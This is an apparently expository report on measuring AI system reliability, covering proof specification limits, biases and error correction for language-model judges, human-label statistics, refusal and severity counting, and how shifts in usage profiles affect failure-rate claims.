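A proof covers every input that its statement describes. Writing one used to take years of expert work, but in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work built on existing fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to find crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs rule out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions for inputs under 64 megabytes, in a modelled computing environment.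 Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

Software checks the finished proof, so the verdict on the stated property is almost never wrong. But a library proven never to crash may still return wrong results. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove.

One of their examples is a program that translates ordinary mathematics into statements for a proof checker. It was given a deliberately false step: if $3^x=5$, then $3^{x+2}=51$. (The right answer is 45.) The program declared $x$ to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies $3^x=5$, and anything follows from an impossible premise, so a checker would accept a proof of the false claim.

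Tolmach and Klaus also cite a study in which 89.5% of an agent's formal statements compiled but only 60.5% were faithful to the original mathematics. So with proofs, someone has to judge the formal statement instead of the answer. This saves a lot of work when one statement covers many answers, as "the program never crashes" does, but very little when every request needs its own statement.

Reference answers suit questions with one short correct answer, such as a date or a sum. The assessor still needs a rule for deciding whether an answer matches the reference, and rigid rules produced much of the apparent sensitivity to wording that Hua and colleagues investigated. A letter or a summary can be written well in many ways, so a good answer may look nothing like the reference.

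### People and language models as judges

Most other answers need a person or a language model to read them. Expert raters can apply requirements that nobody could write as a program, but they disagree with one another. Zhao points out that raters and users may also want different things, and cites a comparison of three older model families in which participants overlooked some wrong answers, particularly to difficult questions. Users' ratings are selective because many people never leave one.

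Language models can judge far more answers than people can, but they have biases of their own. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that most of the judges it tested favoured whichever answer came first, and that judges could prefer longer answers that were no better. Showing the judge one answer at a time avoids the effect of order but not the preference for length. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measured susceptibility to 12 biases, with lower scores being better. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 35.2 overall, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 10.2 and o4-mini 12.3. All three are old models, so current judges may well do better.

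Conversations are harder to judge than single answers. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In one test conversation, the customer mentions a dairy allergy and then asks the agent to confirm the order anyway. The judge has to check the items already in the cart against the allergy.

In 100 simulated conversations, the company's automated quality gate flagged nothing, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. In a later set of 220 conversations, the language model used as a judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, and 114 of those notes concerned the cart or the confirmation step. But its scoring sheet had no category for such faults, so the model marked 113 of them as problems of "brand voice". The gate didn't use the scores, and failed a conversation only if the agent stopped responding or broke a fixed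 rule. The "one in five" in the paper's title therefore describes the company's whole pipeline, and the judge's own accuracy remains unknown.

### How the judge's errors enter the failure rate

Let $p$ be the true failure rate and $q$ the share of answers that the judge flags as failures. The judge's sensitivity is the share of failed answers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of good answers that it passes. Flags come from failures that the judge catches and from good answers that it flags by mistake:

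$$q=p\cdot\text{sensitivity}+(1-p)(1-\text{specificity}).$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p=\frac{q+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}.$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen formula, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) applies it to failure rates, as this section does. Some other papers count correct answers as the positive cases, which swaps the meanings of sensitivity and specificity.

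Suppose a judge flags 3% of answers, catches 90% of failures and passes 98% of good answers. The true failure rate is then 0.01/0.88, or about 1.1%. Of 10,000 answers, about 114 would be failures, and the judge would catch about 102 of them. It would also flag about 198 of the 9,886 good answers, so about two thirds of its 300 flags would be false alarms.

If the judge passes only 97% of good answers, the estimate is zero, because 10,000 good answers alone would produce 300 false alarms. At 96%, the formula gives a negative number. When failures are rare, a small error in the specificity can therefore change the estimate substantially. If the assessor had measured the 98% specificity on 500 good answers, the margin of error would be about 1.2 percentage points either way. The estimated failure rate could then be anything from zero to 2.5%, before allowing for other uncertainty.

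This limit affected a judge used in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) to decide whether points made by different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. The judge recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and rejected 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. If it marked fewer than 3.2% of pairs as similar, the researchers set the corrected rate to zero. That threshold is the judge's measured false-alarm rate, which is uncertain because three mistakes in 94 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%.

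The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, also measures the judge's quality. It equals 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured it for two judges that graded two models' answers to benchmark questions.

| Judge and subject | Answers by Gemma 3 12B | Answers by Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
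| Mistral Large, mathematics | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4 31B, mathematics | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Mistral Large, biology | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 4 31B, biology | 0.18 | 0.53 |

Mistral Large, at 0.09, was barely distinguishable from guessing, and dividing by 0.09 magnifies any error in the numerator elevenfold. These judges are modest, but the differences across rows and columns would matter for better ones too. A judge's accuracy depends on the subject and on which model's answers it grades, so an assessor can't measure it once and reuse the figure for every task group. In biology, Fiedler found a case where applying one model's correction to both models reversed their ranking, with apparently high confidence.

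### Combining a few human labels with many from a judge

To use the formula, people must label some answers so that the assessor can measure the judge's errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the judge's verdicts and the human labels. In tests on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, the 95% intervals contained the true rate in 95–99% of trials but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

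They also give an example in which about 200 human labels produce an interval less than 10 points wide, but the corrected accuracy in that example is zero, which cuts off the interval's lower half. If the same judge's corrected accuracy were one third, their formula would give a width of about 21 points.

An assessor with 200 human labels could instead ignore the judge and calculate the failure rate from the labels alone. Lee and colleagues worked out how accurate a judge must be to improve on that estimate. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini was.

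Prediction-powered inference uses the judge differently. It starts with the failure rate that people find in a small sample, $\bar y$, and adjusts it by comparing how often the judge flags answers in that sample and in a much larger one:

$$\hat p=\bar y+t\,(q_{\text{large}}-q_{\text{small}}).$$

Suppose people find 6 failures in 500 answers, or 1.2%. The judge flags 3.2% of those 500 and 3.0% of 10,000 other answers. With $t=1$, the estimate is 1.2% + 3.0% − 3.2%, or 1.0%. It is lower than 1.2% because the small sample apparently contained slightly more doubtful answers than usual.

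For the judge in the earlier example, $t=1$ is a poor choice. The judge's false alarms add so much noise that the estimate's variance would be about 83% higher than with the human labels alone. A refinement called PPI++ chooses the $t$ that minimizes the variance. Here the best value is about one third, which makes the variance 30% lower than with the human labels alone.

The table applies the variance formulas to the same judge, with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity. It assumes that the labelled answers are a random sample of those given in use and that the number of judge verdicts is unlimited. Each entry is the number of human labels needed for a given precision, relative to the number needed with human labels alone.

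| True failure rate | Rogan–Gladen formula | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 times as many | 0.3 times as many |
| 1% | 2.6 times as many | 0.7 times as many |
| 0.1% | 25 times as many | 0.96 times as many |

At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the best use of this judge reduces human labeling by only 4%, and the Rogan–Gladen formula requires far more labels than using no judge. A judge helps much with rare failures only if its false alarms are even rarer. If this judge wrongly flagged one good answer in 10,000, PPI++ would need about a fifth as many human labels at that failure rate.

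People can also recheck every answer the judge flags. In the example with 10,000 answers, they would read 300 and find the 102 real failures, which would remove the false alarms. But about 12 failures would remain among the 9,700 answers the judge passed. To show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 passed answers are failures, people would have to check about 3,000 of them and find none, which is as many as they would check in an ordinary test without a judge.

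The two methods in the table also depend on different assumptions. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference gives a biased estimate if failures are more common in the labelled sample than in use, for example because the assessor deliberately collected difficult cases. The Rogan–Gladen formula still works in that situation as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but Fiedler's results cast doubt on that assumption when the model changes. Fiedler's simulations favour PPI++ with fresh labels for each model, which is probably the better choice for an assessor who can draw those labels at random from actual use.

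*Noisy but Valid* (2026) provides a statistical test for deciding whether to accept or reject a service. The test accounts for the judge's estimated error rates and limits the chance of a false positive. Like the other corrections, it assumes that the human labels are correct. Adding more judges would not expose errors that people and models share, because judges with the same bias agree with one another.

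### Severity and refusals

The assessor has to define failure before anyone can measure a judge's errors. The definition includes how many attempts the model gets (Pass@1 or Pass@3, for example) and how bad an answer has to be to count as a failure. With fixed labels, the severity of an error can follow from the labels. In the Siemens example, calling a red light green is dangerous, while calling a green light red only affects performance.

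For text, a judge has to grade the answers. Zhao would distinguish between an awkward phrase, an unresolved request and materially wrong advice. Suppose 1,000 billing conversations include 40 with awkward wording, 12 that leave the dispute unresolved and 3 with materially wrong advice. The failure rate is 5.5% if all three count as failures, 1.5% if awkward wording is excluded, and 0.3% if only wrong advice counts. If the judge mistakes one in ten unresolved disputes for wrong advice, the measured rate of wrong advice rises from 0.3% to 0.42%.

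The judge is hardest to calibrate on the most serious grade, because three examples in 1,000 conversations are too few to measure how often it misses wrong advice. Examples could be written for the purpose, but the judge may recognise them more easily than real ones. An assessor could instead give each grade a severity score and report the average, but Zhao treats this as a separate measure from the failure probability. Many mild faults and a few disastrous ones can have the same average.

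Counting refusals as failures can change which model looks more reliable. Suppose assistant A answers 80% of questions correctly, declines 15% and gets 5% wrong, while assistant B answers 88% correctly, declines 2% and gets 10% wrong. A fails 20% of the time and B 12% if refusals count as failures, but the rates fall to 5% for A and 10% for B if they don't.

The comparison of older models that Zhao cites found a similar trade-off. Versions trained to follow instructions were right more often, but they avoided fewer questions and gave more plausible wrong answers. Neither way of counting refusals suits every request. A billing assistant is correct to refuse to reveal another customer's address, but it fails if it refuses to explain a late fee. Zhao's example of a reliability claim limits only serious failures, so an assistant that transferred every customer to a person could satisfy it without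 resolving any disputes. The company would also need a limit on unnecessary transfers.

### Is the difficulty only one of specification?

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues define failure relative to a stated requirement, so a model has no failure rate until somebody says what it is supposed to do. On this view, if people disagree about whether a reply failed, the requirement needs more detail. The requirement for the billing assistant may only need to list a few serious failures, not describe a perfect answer, and experts can apply that list to new replies.

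The opposing view is that no adequate specification exists for general-purpose use. People ask for wedding speeches, comfort and ideas for novels, and often don't know what they want until they see the answer. An assessor could write a requirement for each kind of request, but the assessment would then partly measure the assessor's opinion of what users ought to want. Even conventional software is hard to specify. Tolmach and Klaus note that specifying seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines, took experts years.

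Zhao leaves open whether independent assessors can interpret the same specification consistently. One way to test this is to give two teams the same written requirement and the same answers to judge. If their verdicts differ on 4% of answers, a claimed failure rate of 0.1% means little, because the other team could report a rate many times higher. The teams would probably agree on most billing advice but disagree on many wedding speeches, in which case failure could be judged consistently for some requests but not for others.

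When no written requirement works, an assessor could count an answer as a failure if the user rejects it. This standard is sensible for a wedding speech but poor for medical advice, because a user may accept a wrong answer. An assessor of a general-purpose assistant would therefore need different oracles for different groups of tasks, and should report as unassessed any share of use for which no oracle is adequate.

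## Can usage be measured, and does it stay stable long enough?

The reliability calculations so far used invented or assumed shares of use, such as 60% late-fee disputes for the billing assistant. For a real service, the assessor has to get those shares from usage records and then judge how long they will stay accurate as new users arrive.

### What the companies have counted

The best-known public count of usage is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which drew on a random sample of messages sent from consumer accounts between May 2024 and June 2025. OpenAI said the whole analysis covered 1.5 million conversations. A language model sorted the messages by topic and by whether they were for paid work, so no person had to read them. Harvard Gazette (2025) reports that the researchers compared the model's categories with ones assigned by people. They also tested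 the method on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT messages volunteered by users.

Practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of ChatGPT conversations. Programming made up only 4.2% of messages, according to United Nations University's summary of the study, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues call the study's data the most comprehensive on how people use ChatGPT.

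Anthropic counts conversations with Claude through a tool that it first called Clio and now calls Anthropic Insights. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information can leak from the tool, describes the steps:

1. A language model writes a short description of what the user asked for in each chat, leaving out personal details.
2. A program groups similar descriptions into clusters.
3. The program drops clusters that contain few chats (fewer than 50, for example) or few users.
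4. A language model checks the summary of each remaining cluster for personal information.

Anthropic (2026) found in its March *Economic Index* report that computing and mathematical tasks made up 35% of conversations on Claude.ai, its consumer service. OpenAI and Anthropic count different units and use different categories, but OpenAI's 4% and Anthropic's 35% are too far apart for an assessor to use one service's usage profile to assess the other.

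Both counts are incomplete. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which extends the ChatGPT figures to September 2026, excludes enterprise accounts and the coding tool Codex, so it probably understates business and technical use. In its June *Economic Index* report, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use Claude, because much use now consists of long agent sessions.

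### What outsiders can see

The company that runs a model holds its users' messages. Most other people have to rely on the usage percentages it publishes or on public logs such as WildChat. Anthropic (2026) described a pilot programme that gave more access to three outside teams, from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each team designed a study of roughly 250,000 conversations. The teams wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the teams saw only the resulting categories and percentages.

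Anthropic found that a poorly worded question can produce misleading categories, and that these errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. The teams therefore tested their questions on WildChat first. Some questions that worked well there still produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. The pilot was also slow and took a lot of staff effort, so it would be hard to expand.

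Publishing more detail would increase the risk to privacy. *Clio* (2024) acknowledges that personal information could get through if several safeguards failed together, and that totals could reveal something sensitive about a community without identifying any of its members.

These summaries give a reliability assessment weights but no tasks to test. Knowing that 29% of messages ask for practical guidance doesn't give an assessor a fair sample of those messages or a record of how users word them. The summaries also leave out the rarest uses, because Clio drops small clusters and the ChatGPT study returned some results only for groups of at least 100 users.

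A company that builds its own product on a language model is in a better position because it can keep its own logs and, where privacy rules allow, draw test messages directly from them.

### Estimating the uses that a log has missed

Even a complete log covers only what people have done so far. Suppose a company sorts 10,000 logged conversations into kinds, and 400 of them are the only ones of their kind. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next conversation is of a kind not yet seen is

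$$\frac{N_1}{N}=\frac{400}{10{,}000}=4\%,$$

where $N$ is the number of conversations and $N_1$ the number that are alone in their kind. To see why, take any one conversation out of the log and check whether its kind appears among the other 9,999. For exactly 400 of the 10,000 it doesn't, so about 4% of conversations are new relative to a log of this size.

An assessor who knows nothing about these unseen kinds must allow for failure on all of them, which can add as much as 4 percentage points to the failure probability. That alone exceeds the 2.5% limit in Zhao's example.

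An assessor who can read the logged conversations can do much better, because the same reasoning applies to failures. If experts find that the model failed in 20 of the 400 conversations, unseen kinds add about 20/10,000, or 0.2 percentage points, to the failure rate.

The estimate depends on how finely the company sorts conversations. If it treats every wording as its own kind, nearly every conversation is the only one of its kind and the estimate approaches 100%. If it uses a dozen broad topics, the estimate is zero, even though two conversations on the same topic may have little in common. Nobody can calculate the estimate from the published summaries, because their privacy rules remove the kinds that appear only once.

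### Intervals for the shares of known uses

A short log also leaves doubt about the kinds it does contain. Tunctürk and colleagues propose expressing this doubt with the imprecise Dirichlet model, which adds $s$ imaginary conversations to the $M$ real ones and lets the imaginary ones belong to any group. If $m_k$ of the real conversations belong to group $k$, the group's expected share lies between

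$$\frac{m_k}{M+s}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{m_k+s}{M+s}.$$

Suppose the billing company has logged 200 disputes, 20 of them about cancelled accounts, and sets $s$ to 2. The expected share of cancelled-account disputes lies between 20/202 and 22/202, or 9.9% and 10.9%. For a kind of dispute that never appeared in the log, the range is 0 to 1%.

These ranges are narrower than the real uncertainty because they reflect only the choice of prior. Another 200 disputes could easily include 15 or 27 about cancelled accounts. Including this sampling error widens the 95% range for their share to about 6% to 16%. In the earlier example, the assistant failed on 10% of disputes about cancelled accounts and on 1% of the others combined. Its overall failure probability could therefore be from 1.5% to 2.4%, even if the assessor knew the failure rate for each kind of dispute exactly.

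Tunctürk and colleagues present the formula as part of a method for multi-agent systems. They don't apply it in their case study of chemical hazard statements, because they declared the usage shares instead of estimating them from a log. In the case study, one agent finds a substance's page on the European Chemicals Agency website, another turns the page into images, and a third reads the images and lists the hazard statements.

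Tunctürk and colleagues assessed only the reading step. Each of the three models read the pages for the nine substances ten times, and a program kept the statements that a majority of the models reported. They assumed that 20% of requests concern substances with one hazard statement and 80% concern substances with several. They estimated a range for each model's failure rate, then calculated a range for the vote's failure rate by counting the vote as failed whenever at least two models failed.

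| Reader | Failures, one statement | Failures, several statements | Range for the failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 20 | 0 of 70 | 0.05–3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 of 18 | 7 of 69 | 8.2–12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0 of 20 | 30 of 70 | 33.9–37.7% |
| Vote, calculated from the three models | – | – | 3.6–6.2% |
| Vote, measured | 0 of 20 | 1 of 70 | 1.2–5.0% |

The calculated range assumes that the voting program itself fails once in 1,000 requests. If it failed on 5% of requests, the range would rise to 8.3–10.8%, and voting would lose most of its advantage over Gemini alone. Voting failed only once in the tests, when a server error removed Gemini's answer and one of the two remaining models left out a statement.

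To see how much the usage shares matter, Tunctürk and colleagues varied the share of single-statement substances from 5% to 35%. The vote's range widened from 2.6 to 3.8 points. They conclude that the claim is limited more by evidence about the agents than about usage.

The small number of substances strengthens that conclusion, because ten readings of one page provide much less evidence than readings of ten different pages. Counting each substance once widened the calculated range for the vote to 4.8–40.7%. Testing more substances would help more than a better usage log. A log would also be hard to use here because the groups depend on the correct answer, so someone would have to sort new requests by a visible stand-in, such as molecule size.

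### How far a change in use can move the failure rate

Suppose the shares of use change from $w_g$ to $w'_g$ while each group's failure rate $\lambda_g$ stays the same. The total variation distance,

$$\delta=\tfrac12\sum_g|w'_g-w_g|,$$

is the share of use that has moved from some groups to others. At worst, all of it leaves the group with the lowest failure rate and joins the group with the highest. The overall failure rate therefore changes by at most

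$$|\lambda'-\lambda|\le\delta\,(\lambda_{\max}-\lambda_{\min}).$$

If a tenth of use moves between groups whose failure rates range from 1% to 15%, the overall failure rate changes by at most 0.10 × 14, or 1.4 percentage points. The table applies the same failure rates to changes in use that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported.

| Service and period | Change in shares of use | δ | Largest effect on the failure rate |
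|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, July 2024 to July 2025 | Writing from 36% to 24%, seeking information from 14% to 24% | 0.12 | 1.7 points |
| ChatGPT, year to mid-2025 | Non-work messages from 53% to over 70% | 0.17 | 2.4 points |
| Claude.ai, November 2025 to February 2026 | Coursework from 19% to 12%, personal use from 35% to 42% | 0.07 | 1.0 point |
| Claude chat and Cowork, weekdays to weekends | Personal use from about 35% to just under 50% | 0.15 | 2.1 points |

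These groups are very broad, and dividing them further can only increase $\delta$. The effect on the failure rate may still be far below the maximum. If a tenth of all use moved from writing, which fails 3% of the time, to information, which fails 5% of the time, the overall failure rate would rise by only 0.2 percentage points. The effect depends as much on the difference in failure rates between groups as on the amount of use that moves, as GPT-4o's very different scores on two reading tests illustrated.

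Personal use of Claude changes more between Friday and Saturday than it did over three months. A regular cycle is easier to handle than a trend, provided the log covers the whole cycle. In 2026, tax questions were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. An assessor with only May's log would give tax questions far too little weight for April. Part of the fall in coursework was also seasonal, because some students were on winter break during the February sample.

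Trends are harder to plan for. The share of work messages on consumer ChatGPT accounts fell steadily from July 2024 to December 2025, according to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026). OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that the share of ChatGPT messages sent by people over 35 rose by more than 10 percentage points in a year in France and Czechia.

Some apparent trends in usage may come from changes in the measuring tool. Clio's developers planned to keep updating it to use the latest Claude models, and a new model may sort the same conversations differently.

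### Changes inside a group

The bound fails if the failure rates of the groups change too. Written out in full, the change in the overall rate is

$$\lambda'-\lambda=\sum_g(w'_g-w_g)\lambda_g+\sum_g w'_g(\lambda'_g-\lambda_g).$$

The total variation distance limits only the first sum. The second can grow even if the shares of use stay the same, for example when different people start bringing a given task to the model.

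In Anthropic's March report, the success rate of conversations was about 5 percentage points higher for people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier than for newer users. When Anthropic compared people within the same narrowly defined tasks, the difference was still about 3 points. Claude judged whether the conversations succeeded, so the size of the gap depends partly on its judgment. It also isn't clear whether the gap exists because people learn to use Claude better or because those who do badly leave.

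In either case, suppose many new people join, and experienced users' share of every task falls from 60% to 40%. If new users' failure rate on each task is 3 points higher, the overall failure rate rises by 0.6 points, even though each task still makes up the same share of total use. The assessor could account for this by treating experienced and new users as separate groups, but that doubles the number of groups to test.

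### New products and new versions

A new product can create uses that don't appear in earlier logs. After OpenAI released a new image generator in April 2026, the share of ChatGPT messages involving images and other media rose to 7.8%. Personal agents add kinds of tasks that chat logs don't contain, such as sending email and making purchases through a user's accounts.

Good–Turing estimates don't cover such changes, because they assume that the next conversation comes from the same source as the earlier ones. The consequences of failure also differ, since an agent that misreads a product description may buy the wrong product, whereas a chatbot would give a wrong answer.

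Even a familiar task can take a new form. In Anthropic's June data, people who had Claude write a blog post in a chat typically took 13 rounds of messages, while those who used Claude Code typically wrote a single prompt. An assessor who had measured failures per message would have to redefine the demand before comparing the two.

The service also changes. Zhao's definition of the assessed version includes the model's weights, system prompt, text-generation settings, retrieval system, filters, caches and the rules that route requests between models. Zhao cites a 2023 comparison that found substantial differences in behaviour between versions of ChatGPT only months apart. Changes to the service, its use and the judge each undermine different evidence, so the assessor doesn't always have to start again after a change.

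| What changes | What the assessor can usually keep | What the assessor has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of use | The failure rate of each group | The weighted sum |
| Users or wordings within a group | Results for unaffected groups | Tests on the affected groups |
| Model, prompt, retrieval or filters | The usage profile, at least at first | Tests of the new version |
| Judge or scoring rules | The model's stored answers | The judgements and the human checks on them |

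Frequent updates limit how strong a reliability claim can become. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 about three months apart. A service with 1,000 conversations a day would record about 90,000 in that time. If its operator judged every one and found no failures, the evidence would support a failure rate of at most about 1 in 30,000 by the time the next version came out.

The company could instead run stored messages through the new version before release. This avoids the wait, but somebody still has to judge the new answers. It also works poorly for long conversations, because the user might have replied differently to a different answer.

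### What the remedies cost

A company can make usage of its service more predictable by narrowing what the service accepts. Suppose 4% of the messages to a billing assistant have nothing to do with billing, and the company adds a filter that rejects 95% of them. The off-topic messages that still get through add at most 0.2 percentage points to the failure rate, instead of 4. But if the filter also rejects 1% of genuine billing messages, those rejections add nearly a full percentage point. The restriction makes the service easier to assess but less useful, because customers with other questions have to get help elsewhere.

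Monitoring can detect changes that a company doesn't control, but small samples make it unreliable. Suppose the company tracks 100 equally common groups with 1,000 conversations a week. Even if usage hadn't changed, chance would produce a measured $\delta$ of about 0.12, which is as large as the yearly change in ChatGPT's topics. The company can reduce this error by collecting more conversations or tracking fewer, broader groups, but with broader groups it would miss more of the change within each one.

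Repeated checks also produce false alarms. If each weekly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 93%. Zhao therefore asks for rules that account for repeated decisions. Counting topics won't reveal a change in failure rates, so people must keep judging a sample of answers.

Zhao's remedy is to date each claim and record the versions of the service, the profile and the judge. Light monitoring continues until the review date, and the company runs a full set of tests only after a material change. This costs less than fully assessing every release.

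The shift bound can supply one of the triggers for reassessment. Suppose the billing assistant's upper confidence bound is 1.9%, 0.6 points below the 2.5% limit. If its groups' failure rates range from 0.5% to 10%, a shift of 0.6/9.5, or about 0.06, could use up that margin. The company would reassess once it had good evidence of a shift that large.

Once a reassessment is triggered, the company has no valid claim until it finishes the new assessment. If the trigger is a new model, the company can keep running the old version in the meantime and go without the improvements. If its customers have changed, it can't bring the old ones back, so it has to restrict the service or accept the uncertainty.

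A company can also make its claim hold for longer by stating a higher failure rate. If failure rates range from 1% to 15% across groups, adding 1.4 percentage points to the stated rate covers any shift of up to 10% of usage between groups. For a service that has to stay below 2.5%, that allowance would take up more than half the limit.

### Where a stable profile is plausible

Use is most likely to stay stable where a service handles few kinds of request and the company controls both the inputs and the version. Programs that read hazard statements from a standard web page or extract totals from a supplier's invoices are good candidates. A billing assistant with an established customer base could have a stable profile for months at a time, but after a price rise or a failed payment run it could still receive many disputes of a kind its log had never contained.

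One customer's workflow may stay steady even when use of the platform as a whole changes. Between November 2025 and February 2026, sales outreach and automated trading at least doubled their shares of Claude traffic through Anthropic's API. A claim about all of that traffic would need new weights to account for the growth, but a claim about one company's invoice reader would not.

For a general-purpose assistant, an assessor could publish an average failure rate weighted by recent usage and update it every month. Some broad categories of use are steady enough for this. Practical guidance, for example, stayed at about 29% of ChatGPT messages for a year. But the stronger the reliability claim, the less usage can shift before the claim becomes false. If 1% of use moves from requests on which the assistant almost never fails to requests on which it fails 15% of the time, the overall failure rate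 rises by about 0.15 percentage points, which is enough to break a claim of at most 1 failure in 1,000.

Personal agents are the least likely to have a stable profile. Whenever a user connects another account, the agent can do things it could not do during the assessment.
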